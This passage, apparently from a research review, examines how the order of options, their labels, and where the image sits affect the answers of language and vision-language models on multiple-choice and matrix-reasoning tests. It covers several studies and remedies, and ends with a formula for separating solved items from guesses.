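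Most tests don't keep the correct answer in one position, so these falls don't measure the effect of an ordinary shuffle. Suppose a model knows the answer to 20 per cent of the questions on a four-option test and picks B on 40 per cent of the rest. It scores 52 per cent if the correct answer is always B and 40 per cent if the correct answer's position is random, a fall of 12 points. If the model instead picks D on only 10 per cent of the questions it can't answer, and the correct answer is always D, it scores 28 per cent, and randomising the position raises its score by 12 points. The three small models that improved may have done so because they picked the fixed position less often than chance.

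### Is it the letter or the place?

The option labeled B is also the second in the list, so the PuzzleBench results can't show whether the models favored the letter or the position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) tried to separate the two by reversing the labels, so that the first option was D and the last was A. With the labels reversed, a bias toward the letter A should lead a model to choose the last option more often, while a bias toward the first position should lead it to choose D more often.

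Each question showed a photograph of, say, a bird, dog or aircraft and asked which of four descriptions matched it. The wrong descriptions were of unrelated things, such as food or vehicles, on easy questions, and of the species or models most similar to the one pictured on hard questions. The correct answer appeared about equally often under each letter.

LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose fairly evenly among the options on easy questions about birds, but on hard ones it picked A nearly three times as often as it should have, wherever A appeared in the list, which indicates a bias towards the letter itself. InternVL2.5-8B leaned only slightly towards A on hard questions. Both letter and position influenced Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When the list was reversed, it chose D, which came first, far too often on hard questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether it favoured A or C in the ordinary list.

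The preference also appeared with numbers, which Raven's tests use to label their options. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues labelled the options 1 to 4, LLaVA favoured 1 in both directions. Its accuracy on hard questions about cars, with the cars' names left out, fell from 40.4 per cent with letters to 26.1 per cent with numbers, close to chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the same questions fell from 70.0 to 65.9 per cent.

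The preferences for particular letters grew with difficulty, but reversing the labels could also hurt accuracy on questions that a model usually got right in the ordinary format. When the options named aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 98.0 per cent of the medium questions correctly in the ordinary format and 43.1 per cent with the labels reversed. Given its accuracy in the ordinary format, the model is unlikely to have been guessing by position. It may have identified the right description but given the letter that usually goes with that position, for example A for the first option even though it was labelled D. This mistake would lower accuracy without making the model choose any letter more often overall, because the correct answers were evenly spread. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the larger model in the same family, answered 99.7 per cent of these questions correctly in the ordinary format and 100 per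 cent with the labels reversed.

The bias was greater on hard questions, where the wrong options closely resembled the right one. Matrix items often have similar options too. Distractors in the original RAVEN dataset differ from the correct answer in one attribute, and the invented item has three black triangles. If models default to a particular label when options look alike, matrix items should show this bias more than most questions about photographs do.

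### Small changes in average scores

Effects were much smaller on other tests with pictures. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, collected 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions in seven subjects, one of which consists of the pattern and spatial puzzles used in IQ tests. They gave the options as text next to a picture. When they shuffled the options, accuracy fell by an average of 0.33 percentage points and the models' ranking stayed the same. The models in the shuffling experiment were drawn from the eleven tested in this format: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-3.2, Mistral-Medium-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro.

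The average could still hide an effect on the IQ puzzles. Dang and colleagues weight the seven subjects equally, so a 2.3-point fall on the puzzles with no change elsewhere would produce the same 0.33-point fall in the average. The puzzles were the hardest subject for the commercial models on average. In the original format, Gemini-3-Pro, the best of them, scored 72.1 per cent on the puzzles and 86.3 per cent overall.

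*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about 500 film clips instead of pictures. Each question had six options. The first four were possible answers, and the last two stated that a visual or an audio detail in the question was wrong. Half of the questions contained a false detail, such as calling a maroon shirt blue, and for those questions one of the last two options was correct. The researchers ran each model with the options in their usual order and in three random orders.

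On the questions with a false detail, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points for five of the eight open models (OLA, OmniVinci, Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni). Baichuan-Omni-1.5 gained 2.1 points and Video-SALMONN-2 gained 5.4, while Qwen3-Omni fell by 11.2, from 48.2 to 37.0 per cent. The five stable models had originally answered under 9 per cent of these questions correctly, so their accuracy could not fall far, and their stability is weak evidence of how order affects them.

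The ordinary questions in the same test give a different picture.

| Model | False detail, usual order | False detail, shuffled | Ordinary, usual order | Ordinary, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 3.4 | 2.3 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| OmniVinci | 3.3 | 4.1 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.3 | 8.4 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 4.5 | 4.1 | 71.9 | 69.4 |
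| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.2 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |

Shuffling the options changed the accuracy of six of the eight open models by more than 2 points on the ordinary questions. Qwen3-Omni gained about 12 points on these and lost about as many on questions that contained a false detail. In the usual order, it often chose the last two options, which was right when the question contained a false detail and wrong when it didn't. Shuffling weakened this tendency. The gain and loss nearly cancelled in the average over both kinds of question, which Nguyen and colleagues call balanced accuracy, so that average hides the effect of order, rising only from 45.9 to 46.4 per cent.

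### Equal scores, different answers

This kind of cancellation is normal when researchers shuffle options at random. A model that always picks the first of five options on a test with a balanced key scores about 20 per cent both before and after the shuffle, because the shuffle moves about as many correct answers into first place as out of it. But the option it chose before is still first on only about one question in five, so the model picks different content on about 80 per cent of the questions. A score can therefore stay the same even when the model chooses entirely by position.

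In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, on 1,037 five-option questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each model answered the questions with the options in their original order and in a shuffled order. The table shows how many questions each model got right only in the original order ("lost") and only in the shuffled order ("gained"), which total scores don't show separately.

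| Model | Original | Shuffled | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 98.5% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 17 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 | 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 130 | 129 |

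QwQ-32B had the same score both times, although 64 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) changed 308 answers in this way, or 30 per cent of the test, and its score moved by less than a point. These counts leave out changes from one wrong option to another, so the true number of changed answers must be higher.

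Ku concludes that the two small models were answering partly at random, not by position, because their losses and gains were so similar. This is weak evidence, because the imaginary model above would also lose about as many questions as it gained. Two other results support the conclusion better. None of the eight models chose any letter significantly more often than the rest. And when Ku asked each question five times without shuffling the options, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer every time on only 35.3 per cent of questions, compared with 92.8 per cent for GPT-5. Many of the smaller model's 308 changes would therefore probably have happened without shuffling.

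When the options were reordered, the strongest models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched between right and wrong answers on about 1 per cent or fewer of the LSAT questions. But they also got almost every question right, and a model that can solve a question doesn't have to rely on position. The same models do much worse on visual puzzles. GPT-5 scored 58.8 per cent on the IQ puzzles in the Vietnamese test, and 54.0 per cent on the written matrices that Haznitrama's team used. Its stability on the LSAT doesn't show that it would be stable on questions it often gets wrong.

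### Rearranging options the model has ruled out

Models change their answers more often when they answer without reasoning first. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested ten "System One" models, which read a question once and return a probability for each option without writing anything. Two were general language models used in this way (Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B), three were commercial products (Jev 1.13, Mercury Decide and GPT-6 Luna), and five were open models trained for such decisions (Torchcast 12B, Kev 9B, Intern-Decision 4B, Tev1 4B and Laya). Averaged over five sets of text questions, shuffling the options once changed 5.3 per cent of Jev 1.13's answers, the lowest rate, and 30.6 per cent of Laya's, the highest.

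The comparison with the LSAT results suggests that reasoning protects against order effects, but the questions and models also differed. Ku switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which lowered their scores by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but that experiment did not involve shuffling. Repeating the shuffle in the same model with reasoning on and off would test this directly.

Reordering changed answers more often when there were more options. Huang and colleagues varied the number of wrong options in questions that asked for the topic of a message or the purpose of a bank customer's request. The average flip rate of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B rose from 4.1 per cent with two options to 5.7 with four, 8.5 with eight and 14.4 with twenty. Results from four-option exams may therefore understate the effect of reordering on matrix items with eight options.

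To find out why, they also had the models judge each option alone, answering yes or no to whether it was correct. These judgements indicate how certain a model is without any effect of option order. Shuffling the options changed over a third of Qwen3-8B's answers when its top-rated option had less than 80 per cent of the total probability, and 7 per cent when that option had at least 99.9 per cent. The model was uncertain more often when there were more options, which would explain the rising flip rate. Qwen3-8B's confidence when it saw the whole list was a poor guide to which answers would change, because it averaged between 93 and 99.5 per cent in all these groups.

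The model's answer usually moved among its top three options, which seems to suggest that only the order of those three matters. Huang and colleagues tested this with controlled shuffles on 600 questions with twenty options each. One shuffle rearranged only the top three options among their existing positions. Another moved only the other seventeen, so the top three kept their positions and letters.

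| What moved | Qwen3-8B, answers changed | Gemma 4 12B, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| only the top three options | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| only the other seventeen | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| all twenty | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Rearranging the seventeen very unlikely options changed about as many answers as rearranging the likely ones. When judged alone, those seventeen together got no more than 0.1 per cent of Qwen3-8B's probability on most questions. A preference for a letter or position can't explain these changes, because the likely options kept the same letters and positions. Even when Qwen3-8B gave its top option at least 90 per cent of the probability, moving the others changed 10.7 per cent of its answers.

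In the invented item, this would be like swapping the striped star (number 4) with the white circle (number 1) and finding that the test-taker now picks the upside-down triangle instead of the correct one, although neither triangle has moved. None of the explanations for people's choices easily predicts this. For example, a person who stops at the first good-enough figure would skip the star and the circle in either order and reach the same triangle first. Models can therefore depend on order in a way that has no obvious human counterpart, at least on long lists of text. The effect might be smaller on a matrix item, which has only five implausible figures to rearrange instead of seventeen.

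### Choosing an answer, then finding its label

A model that answers with a letter has to decide which option is right and work out which letter belongs to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B do these one after the other. The researchers used four-option school science questions to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal values.

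A probe reading the network's middle layers just after the last option could already predict which option the model would choose. At the words that introduce the answer, a probe could do this only in late layers. Wong and colleagues then reassigned the letters at random while keeping the option texts in the same order. The early signal still predicted the chosen text's position in the list but not its letter, while the late signal predicted the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach its letter shortly before answering. Wong and colleagues call the second step binding, and report that experiments in which they altered the models' internal values support the same account.

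Option order could lead a model to choose the wrong content, or to choose the right content and then give the wrong letter. The second kind of mistake would fit the collapse of Qwen2.5-VL-3B when its labels were in reverse order, though nobody has probed that model on those questions. Choosing the content also involves position, since the early signal records the chosen option by its place in the list. As the models read on, they also track whether an earlier option was correct, but this can't help with the first option because nothing comes before it.

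Removing the labels would solve the problem if binding were its only cause. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) tested this in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 191 questions about details in photographs. They tried every possible order of the options, 24 for questions with four options and 2 for questions with two. In the version without labels, they counted the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

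| Format | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters shown, model gives a letter | 40.3% | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Letters shown, answer taken from the option text | 44.7% | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| No letters, answer taken from the option text | 46.6% | 28.3% | 61.3% |

Removing the labels more than tripled the share of questions with a stable answer, so labels were clearly part of the problem. But the answers to nearly 39 per cent of the questions still depended on the order. This standard is stricter than a flip rate based on one shuffle, because a single different answer in 24 orders makes a question count as order-dependent. LLaVA-1.5-7B was also very weak on these questions. Random guessing would average 36 per cent, so the model may have had little besides order on which to base its answers. Cheng and colleagues report that order also affected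 Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, both with and without labels.

One of their examples resembles the controlled shuffles. In a question about a cartoon character on a clock, the correct answer, Mickey Mouse, stayed second in the list while the three wrong answers changed places. LLaVA-1.5-7B switched to Bugs Bunny, whether or not the options had letters.

They trace the remaining effect to three features of how the models work. The two main ones are positional encoding, which tags each piece of text with its place in the prompt, and causal masking, which lets the model use only earlier text when it processes each piece. Because of the masking, the model can use all the other options when it processes the last one, but none of them when it processes the first. Rearranging poor options therefore changes the context in which the model processes the good ones, which plausibly explains the result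 Huang's team found with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. The third feature, rounding in the model's arithmetic, matters less.

### What the remedies achieve

One kind of remedy estimates a model's preference for each label and subtracts it. Atabuzzaman and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to A, B, C and D on questions with no real content and on a tenth of the real questions. They averaged the two and removed the part that was common to all four letters, which left a bias *B* for each. The corrected score of an option with raw score *L* is then:

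L′ = L − B / (1 + e^(c − 2))

Here *c* is the model's confidence, which is its highest raw score minus the average of all four scores. At a confidence of 2 the method subtracts half of the bias, and at 6 it subtracts less than 2 per cent. For example, if a model gave A 40 per cent of the probability instead of 25, the bias would be 0.15, and at a confidence of 2 the method would lower A's score by 0.075. The formula can change an answer only in close decisions, where the two options' scores differ by less than about 0.9.

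It helped LLaVA-v1.5-13B substantially on some questions. Accuracy on medium-difficulty dog breeds (with names) rose from 45.0 to 66.3 per cent, which implies that the model had been close to undecided on at least a fifth of them. LLaVA's other gains ranged from nothing to 18.9 points. Changes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.8. A fixed correction for each letter can't remove the effect of rearranging the other options, because that effect differs from question to question.

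A second remedy is to ask the question several times in different orders and combine the answers. To save time, researchers often use only rotations, moving the first option to the end until every option has been in every place. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, averaging over rotations roughly halved most models' flip rates but never brought them to zero. Eight options have 40,320 possible orders, which form 5,040 groups of eight rotations each, and this method uses only the group that contains the original order. Within a group, each option almost always follows the same neighbour, so averaging doesn't remove any effect of how the other options are arranged.

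Huang's team propose a method called Runoff that avoids this. The model first scores each option alone. Runoff ranks the options by score and keeps the fewest top options that together hold at least 99 per cent of the probability, with a minimum of three. The model then sees only these finalists, once in each rotation of that ranking, and Runoff averages the results. In the invented item, the finalists might be the correct triangle (5), the upside-down one (7) and the small one (3), which the model would compare in the orders 5-7-3, 7-3-5 and 3-5-7. No step uses the original order, so it can't affect the answer. In this example the model reads 17 options (8 + 3 × 3), compared with 64 for the full set of rotations (8 × 8).

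The table shows averages over the five sets of questions, in per cent.

| Model | Flip rate: one listing | Rotations | Runoff | Accuracy: one listing | Rotations | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
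| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Torchcast 12B | 15.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| Kev 9B | 12.5 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Intern-Decision 4B | 14.7 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Tev1 4B | 12.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Laya | 30.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 42.3 | 42.4 |

Jev 1.13 and Mercury Decide still had a few flips because they can give different probabilities for identical requests. Runoff's main weakness is that the first round can eliminate the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, the finalists included it only 90 per cent of the time. Compared with rotations, runoff did worst on reasoning questions with ten options, trailing by 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B and 3.1 on Gemma 4 12B. Matrix items also require reasoning, so these results may predict runoff's performance on them better than the averages do.

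Scoring every option separately is the simplest way to guarantee that order has no effect, but it lowered accuracy in the same experiments. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B averaged 63.3 per cent when the winner of Runoff's first round, which scores options separately, was taken as the answer. That was about five points below the average of about 68.3 per cent from a single ordinary listing. Adding Runoff's second round, which compares options, raised the average to 69.0 per cent.

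Cheng and colleagues change the model itself. They give every option the same position tag and stop the options from influencing one another's internal values, which removes most of the effect of order but lowers accuracy. They then train a small set of added parameters so that the altered model reproduces the original model's preferences. The trained models answer after seeing the options in only one order. Averaged over their tests, the share of questions that the models got right in every order was 1.95 to 4.20 percentage points higher than after ordinary training on correct answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, but not LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share was also higher than with majority voting over many orders.

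This remedy needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial systems. Runoff doesn't need this access, although it works best if the model returns probabilities. It was tested only on text options, so anyone applying it to matrix items would first have to check how well a vision-language model can judge a single figure against the matrix.

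## Does it matter to models where the options stand relative to the problem?

Miller and Raven changed where the options stood relative to the matrix, which shuffling a list doesn't do. For a language model that receives only text, the nearest equivalent is to put the options before the problem instead of after it. This lowers small models' accuracy much more than shuffling the options does.

### Reading the problem last

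Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 language models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families on reading-comprehension questions with four options. The models were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions with the passage before the question and options, and again with the passage after them.

| Test | Passage first | Passage last |
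|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| SciQ | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| RACE-M | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| RACE-H | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 54.5% |

The gap averages 14.7 percentage points and is largest on the two RACE tests, whose passages are roughly three to four times as long as those in the other tests.

One of three explanations Ok and Lee considered was that training data rarely includes the passage-last format. If so, instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, should widen the gap, because it mostly uses passage-first prompts. But in nine pairs of models, the gap was about the same with and without instruction tuning. Five worked examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy only from 54.5 to 57.6 per cent. This evidence is less conclusive than Ok and Lee suggest, because models may learn to read passages first much earlier in training,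 and five examples may be too few to undo that.

When asked to repeat an option, the models reproduced it word for word at least 94 per cent of the time when the passage came last, slightly more often than when it came first. This counts against another possible explanation, that the models lose information about the options as they process the passage.

Ok and Lee favour the third explanation, the causal masking that stops a model from using later text. If the options come first, the model forms its internal representation of every option without the passage and can't revise it later. The last step, which produces the answer, can draw on both the options and the passage, but it has to do all the comparing by itself. Two results support this well. With the passage last, the models did little better than the 52.8 per cent they scored with no passage at all. And Flan-T5 models, which process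 the whole prompt in both directions before answering, lost only 2.3 points. (BERT-type models, which also read in both directions, lost nothing, but they scored under 22 per cent, below chance, so they had nothing to lose.)

They also put the passage first but blocked the models from using it when processing the options, and accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent. That is ten points worse than having no passage, so the block must have disrupted the models in other ways too. A gentler intervention gives more convincing evidence. When the passage came last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy to 62.8 per cent, which closes more than half of the gap between the two orders. A model that reasons in writing might depend less on the order because it could restate the options itself, though this is speculation.

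One result resembles the children's preference for near options. Putting the passage last lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A, but by only 9.9 when it was D, the option closest to the passage. Ok and Lee attribute this difference to closeness. But a model that chooses D whenever it can't use the passage would produce the same pattern, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

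### Moving the picture past the options

Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, kept the list of options fixed and moved only the picture that the question was about. The study used the Jev-style method of answering in a single reading. A program takes the model's scores for the K option letters, z₁ to z_K, and turns them into probabilities, the highest of which decides the answer:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

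Zhang applied this method to seven open vision-language models: four from the Qwen family, two LLaVA models and Idefics3-8B. The models answered 300 questions from each of six collections, whose subjects included everyday photographs, satellite images, pet breeds and university-level problems.

| Where the picture is | Answers changed | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
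| before everything | (baseline) | 70.8% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| before the question | 4.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| between question and options | 18.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| after everything | 41.0% | 52.2% | 64.8% | 35.3% |

Moving the picture from the start to the end changed 41.0 per cent of answers and lowered the score by 18.6 points. The score fell even though the picture was now closer to the point where the model answers, so being close evidently doesn't make up for coming after the options. On one collection, 4 to 6 tokens (small pieces of text) separated the picture from that point, compared with 45 to 51 when the picture came first.

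Distance and order change together in the main comparison, so Zhang added a control that moved the picture across the option list while keeping its distance from the answer the same. Between 14 and 72 per cent of answers still changed, so distance can't be the whole cause. The effect also doesn't depend on comparing options in a list, because moving the picture to the end still changed 42.3 per cent of answers in two of the collections when the models judged each option alone.

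Reassigning the letters while leaving the options in order barely changed the effect of the picture's position. But it changed 39.3 per cent of answers when the picture came last, compared with 15.5 per cent when it came first. The models probably relied more on the letters when they used the picture less successfully.

The averages hide large differences between models. On 26 pet breeds, Idefics3-8B's accuracy fell from 59.0 to 2.3 per cent, slightly below chance. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.3 per cent on the same questions both times, but changed 19.7 per cent of its answers. Within a model family, larger models seem to be less affected. On a full set of 1,145 questions about photographs, moving the picture to the end changed 26.1 per cent of answers from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 15.4 per cent from the 4-billion one and 12.3 per cent from the 8-billion one. These data don't show how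 far this trend continues in much larger models.

Other experiments also found that models usually do best when the picture comes first. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that three open models lost 6 to 26 points of accuracy when the question and options came before the picture. Copying internal values from the picture-first run into the middle layers of the picture-last run sharply raised accuracy, but copying them into early layers had almost no effect. *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (2026) reports that the order of picture and text affected answers in an evaluation of fourteen models.

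The evidence on middle positions is less clear. *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write their answers, moving the picture through the text a tenth of the way at a time. It reports a U-shaped curve, with the worst results in the middle, whereas Zhang found a steady decline. However, its table for the middle position repeats the figures for the end position exactly, on all seven benchmarks and both models. This is probably a mistake, so the evidence for the U shape comes from the paper's graphs.

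MuirBench, whose questions involve several images, was an exception in their results. Putting the images last raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 36.9 to 40.4 per cent and left the 7-billion-parameter version's almost unchanged. A matrix item cut into separate images is more like a MuirBench question than a question about one photograph, so the usual advantage of putting images first may not apply to it.

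### One page or separate pictures?

A tester can give a model a matrix item as one image of the whole page, or send each cell and option as a separate image. Only the whole-page image preserves placement as Miller and Raven varied it. When the images are separate, the options still have an order, but they are no longer below or beside the matrix.

In *The Dawn of LMMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave whole pages of Raven-style items to GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely known model that accepted images. They judged its answers reasonable, but found it more reliable when they split the page into sub-figures and explained the arrangement in words. The comparison is of historical interest only, because the work consists mainly of selected examples and illustrates each method with just two items. One of the whole-page items was a 3 × 3 matrix, while both of the split items were 2 × 2, so the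 split items may have been easier.

A later and much larger test suggests the opposite. *VisioMath* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,800 school mathematics questions in which every option is a diagram. Combining all the pictures for a question into one image, instead of sending them separately, improved accuracy.

| Model | Separate images | One combined image | Separate, with labels attached |
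|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.7% | 47.6% | 50.1% |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 24.6% | 26.3% | 27.2% |

The reasoning model Seed1.6-Thinking's score also rose, from 72.3 to 78.7 per cent. The last column suggests that separate images are harder because a model has to work out which picture belongs to which letter, and attaching the letter to the picture makes that easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, gained only 0.9 points from labels, perhaps because it mismatched pictures and letters less often.

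Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on these questions when the option images looked alike and when the problem included a picture, and matrix items have both features. It scored 86.2 per cent on questions with the least similar images and 76.9 per cent on those with the most similar. It scored 86.2 per cent when the problem was only text and 75.2 per cent when the problem included a picture. These comparisons are between different questions, so other differences may contribute to the gaps.

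Showing a model the whole page also has a drawback, because the model has to keep track of where everything is. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested whether models could locate cells in pictures of grids. Adding row and column labels at the border raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's score from 29.6 to 88.8 per cent. Even GPT-6.1 scored only 43.3 per cent on mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, and 88.8 per cent with the labels. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did much worse on 12 × 12 boards than on 6 × 6 ones, so a 3 × 3 matrix should cause less difficulty. But a model that misjudges which cell is above the blank will look for the wrong rule, and its error may be unrelated to the options.

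### Showing each option with the problem

The alternatives described so far give the model all the options together. Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, asked what information a model needs when it processes each visual option. The model had to choose which part of a web page to click from up to 16 small pictures cut from a screenshot. In one design, the model processed each picture alone. In another, it processed each picture after reading the request, such as an instruction to open an account, but without the other pictures. A comparison system, OneJev, processed the request and all the pictures in one sequence.

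| What accompanies each picture | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 78.4% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 0% |
| the request | 89.6% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| the request and the other pictures | 90.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 7.6–10.1% |

Reading the request first raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points, and the flip rate stayed at zero, as in programs that score options separately. OneJev was still somewhat more accurate, but its advantage doesn't come mainly from processing the pictures together. When Li retrained the model so that the pictures couldn't influence one another, it lost only about one point on new websites and less than half a point on new subject areas. On pictures cut from phone screens, reading the request recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by processing each picture alone.

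Together with Ok and Lee's results, this suggests that a model should already have the problem available when it processes each option. For a matrix item, that would mean giving it the matrix and one option at a time. The model would then not see how far each option is from the blank on the printed page, so moving the options there could not change its answer, as long as the cut-out figures stayed identical.

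It is unclear whether the model would solve the items well, since Li did not study tasks that require comparing options. On about a quarter of the web-page choices, the model internally represented the correct picture and its closest rival almost identically. In those cases it ranked the correct one first only about 70 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent elsewhere. The three black triangles in the invented item could cause the same problem.

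### Distance on a page

None of the sources consulted describes an experiment that tests a model with the options in different positions around a Raven matrix. In the closest experiment, from *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) placed each of 10,000 pictures in every cell of a 3 × 3 grid in turn, with eight unrelated pictures in the other cells. They then asked whether any picture in the grid matched a caption.

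| Model | Best cell | Worst cell | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 91.6% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.2% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 77.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.2% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The matching picture was always present, so a model inclined to answer yes would score well in every cell. That inclination can't explain the differences between cells, which are also too large to be due to chance. No single cell was best for all the models, and the centre was the best cell for Gemma but the worst for InternVL. *CIVET* (2025) similarly found that models' accuracy in recognising an object's properties varied considerably with its position in a 9 × 9 scene.

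These experiments show that where something appears on a page can affect whether a model recognises it. They don't show which of several figures a model would choose, and neither experiment includes a blank that an option could be near.

The experiments on prompts provide even less evidence about nearness, because order in a sequence is not the same as distance on a page. Suppose a program cuts a page into squares the size of a matrix cell, seven to a row, and passes them to the language part of a model row by row. The options immediately to the right of the blank and immediately below it are equally close to it on the page, but the first comes one step after the blank in the sequence and the second comes seven steps after. Real systems use smaller patches, which makes the difference in steps larger.

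Moving the options could therefore affect a model for reasons that don't apply to children. If the options in the invented item are below the matrix, all eight come after it in the sequence. If they are to the right, in two rows level with the matrix's lower two rows, options 1 to 4 come before the black circle and black square in the bottom row. Because of causal masking, the language part then couldn't use those two cells when processing options 1 to 4, but could when processing 5 to 8. A model might find the key more easily in the lower row, at either end, whereas Miller and Raven's children favoured the end nearest the matrix. But the effect may be small or absent, because the vision part of most models combines information from the whole picture before the language part receives it. Zhu and colleagues found that this vision part represented a picture about equally well whichever cell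 it was in, and trace the uneven results to the language part.

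## How should position effects be tested and reported?

A test score combines the items that a person or model solved with the guesses that happened to be right. A simple formula separates the two:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

Here k is the share of items solved and g is the chance that a guess is correct. Suppose a solver works out 60 per cent of a set of eight-option items (k = 0.6) and picks the first option on the rest. If the test has a balanced key, the first option is correct on one item in eight (g = 0.125), so accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.125, or 65 per cent. If the first option is correct on a quarter of the items (g = 0.25), accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. A researcher who assumed g = 0.125 in the second case would estimate k at about 66 per cent, nearly six points too high.

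Rotating the options on every item by one place, so that the last becomes the first, leaves the score on the balanced test at 65 per cent, because the first option is still correct on an eighth of the items. But the solver changes its answer on all of the 40 per cent of items it hadn't solved, because a different figure now comes first. On the unbalanced test, the same rotation would lower the score from 70 to about 64 per cent if the other correct answers were spread evenly across the remaining positions.

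The formula assumes that position bias affects only unsolved items. Miller and Raven's observations give some reason to doubt this, since a child who settles on a familiar figure near the blank might have found the correct answer by looking further. Suppose the preference for first place also overrides a tenth of the items that the solver would otherwise get right. The solver then answers 46 per cent of the items by position and scores just under 60 per cent on the balanced test. Correcting that score for guessing gives a k of 54 per cent, so the bias looks like a lack of ability even though the key is balanced.

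The calculation also assumes that correct answers are distributed across positions in the unsolved items as they are in the whole test. If the solver fails 24 of 60 items, the correct answer should come first in about three of them. If it comes first in six, the solver scores 70 per cent even though the test as a whole is balanced.

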